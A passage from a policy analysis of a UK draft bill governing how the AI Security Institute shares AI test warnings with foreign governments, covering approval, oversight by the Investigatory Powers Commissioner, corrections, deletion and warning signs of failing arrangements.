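ControlAI's May draft of the bill would require the Home Secretary to publish a yearly summary of international meetings, working groups and engagement with other governments. It doesn't require a list or even a count of disclosures. The Home Secretary could truthfully report twelve meetings with Canada without mentioning that the UK had sent Canada a customer's name.

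The draft gives the disclosure power to the Home Secretary but doesn't specify who must approve a disclosure in practice. British officials can usually exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, so a fairly junior official might be able to approve one. No independent body has to review the decision. The draft entitles the Intelligence and Security Committee to see the full emergency plans but doesn't specify who may read the restricted annex, where the disclosed secrets would be.

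Parliament could fill these gaps with a few additions:

- A named senior official may approve a warning without personal data. The Home Secretary must personally approve sending names or test methods, or overriding a supplier's objection.
- The department records every disclosure within 24 hours and sends the Investigatory Powers Commissioner a copy within a week.
- The Commissioner can see foreign partners' material and can order the minister to send a correction or ask the recipient to delete something.
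- The annual report gives the number of disclosures, and how many contained personal data, were urgent, overrode a supplier or needed correction. The annex names the recipients and goes to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

IPCO would need money for this. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. It would also need people who understand AI tests, although it already has a Technology Advisory Panel.

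#### The cost in time

Review can delay a warning until it is useless. IPCO staff aim to decide urgent police applications for communications data, such as records of who called whom, within six working hours. In the earlier example, AISI drafted a warning at 4pm on Monday, and the first warning went out at 8pm. If AISI had needed approval on IPCO's timetable, the answer might have arrived on Tuesday afternoon.

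Officials would probably also overuse a faster process for urgent AI warnings. The proportion of applications that public authorities marked as urgent more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. IPCO found that some authorities were misusing the label, which delayed routine cases. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the proportion fell to 18% by November.

The prospect of a long investigation after every disclosure would also add to officials' existing bias towards silence.

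These are good reasons not to require prior approval for warnings without names or dangerous methods. A reviewer can examine these warnings the following week. For urgent surveillance warrants, British law already allows a minister to act first and a judge to decide within three working days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the judge can order the agency to destroy the material. But a British judge can't order the destruction of a copy already sent to Ottawa, so independent approval before sending makes more sense for customers' names and test methods, except when someone's life is in immediate danger.

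### Correcting and recalling information

Suppose AISI's second team finishes testing on Wednesday and finds that the model can break into hospital networks only if they lack recent updates. Hospitals that have installed the updates can reconnect the model. AISI should send this finding to everyone who received Monday's warning, and the recipients should send it to everyone they passed the warning to.

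British law sometimes requires senders to pass corrections on. Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act, a sender must notify the recipient without delay if personal data turn out to be incorrect or their transfer unlawful. The UK GDPR also generally requires organisations to tell recipients about corrections to personal data. Neither rule covers an error in a test result that identifies nobody, so the caveat should include a promise to pass on corrections.

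A correction can fail even if the sender issues it promptly. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a notice that an Iraqi defector (not Curveball) had fabricated information, but the agency didn't withdraw his earlier reports. Analysts who found those reports didn't see the warning, and his claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories still appeared in an American intelligence estimate that October and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

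A useful correction gives the reference number of the original, quotes the wrong sentence and supplies the right one. In it, the sender asks the recipient to attach the correction to every copy and to any report based on the original, to tell everyone it shared the information with, and to confirm by a set date that it has done so. The sender also asks what the recipient did because of the error, since correcting the document won't, for example, unfreeze an innocent customer's account that police froze.

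If the UK should never have sent the information, it has to ask the recipient to delete it. Even after an email is recalled, its contents may remain in a backup, a briefing or someone's memory. Recipients may not know where all their copies are. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that GCHQ can't account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable storage devices. The Commissioner said GCHQ still didn't understand clearly enough where they were or whether it could recover them. If an ally asked GCHQ to delete a file that someone had copied to one of these devices, GCHQ couldn't confirm that it was gone.

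Deletion can also destroy evidence, such as the original message that a wrongly arrested customer may need to prove what happened. In that case the recipient should keep the file from investigators but leave it available to the reviewer and the courts. If a test method leaks, the recipient should delete every copy it can find, and the UK should assume that some copies survive and should change the test.

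### Signs that an arrangement is failing

A failing arrangement may look efficient to the officials running it, because disclosures go out quickly and nobody objects. The first signs of trouble are often in the records. Officials may copy the same justification into every entry, mark nearly everything as urgent, or let assessments of the recipient expire. If a partner has received 200 warnings and never asked to pass one on, it may have had no need to, or it may be passing them on without asking. A complete lack of corrections is also suspicious, because some early findings about a new model are bound to be wrong.

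Other signs come from outside. A developer may start refusing tests, an ally may send vaguer reports, or a customer's name may appear in a foreign court case unrelated to AI. A partner that used to ask about one customer may start asking for whole registers.

Any one of these signs is a reason to pick 20 recent disclosures at random and ask the partner what happened to each. If the partner can't or won't answer for several of them, the UK should stop sending it names and test methods until it does, but keep sending warnings that contain neither.
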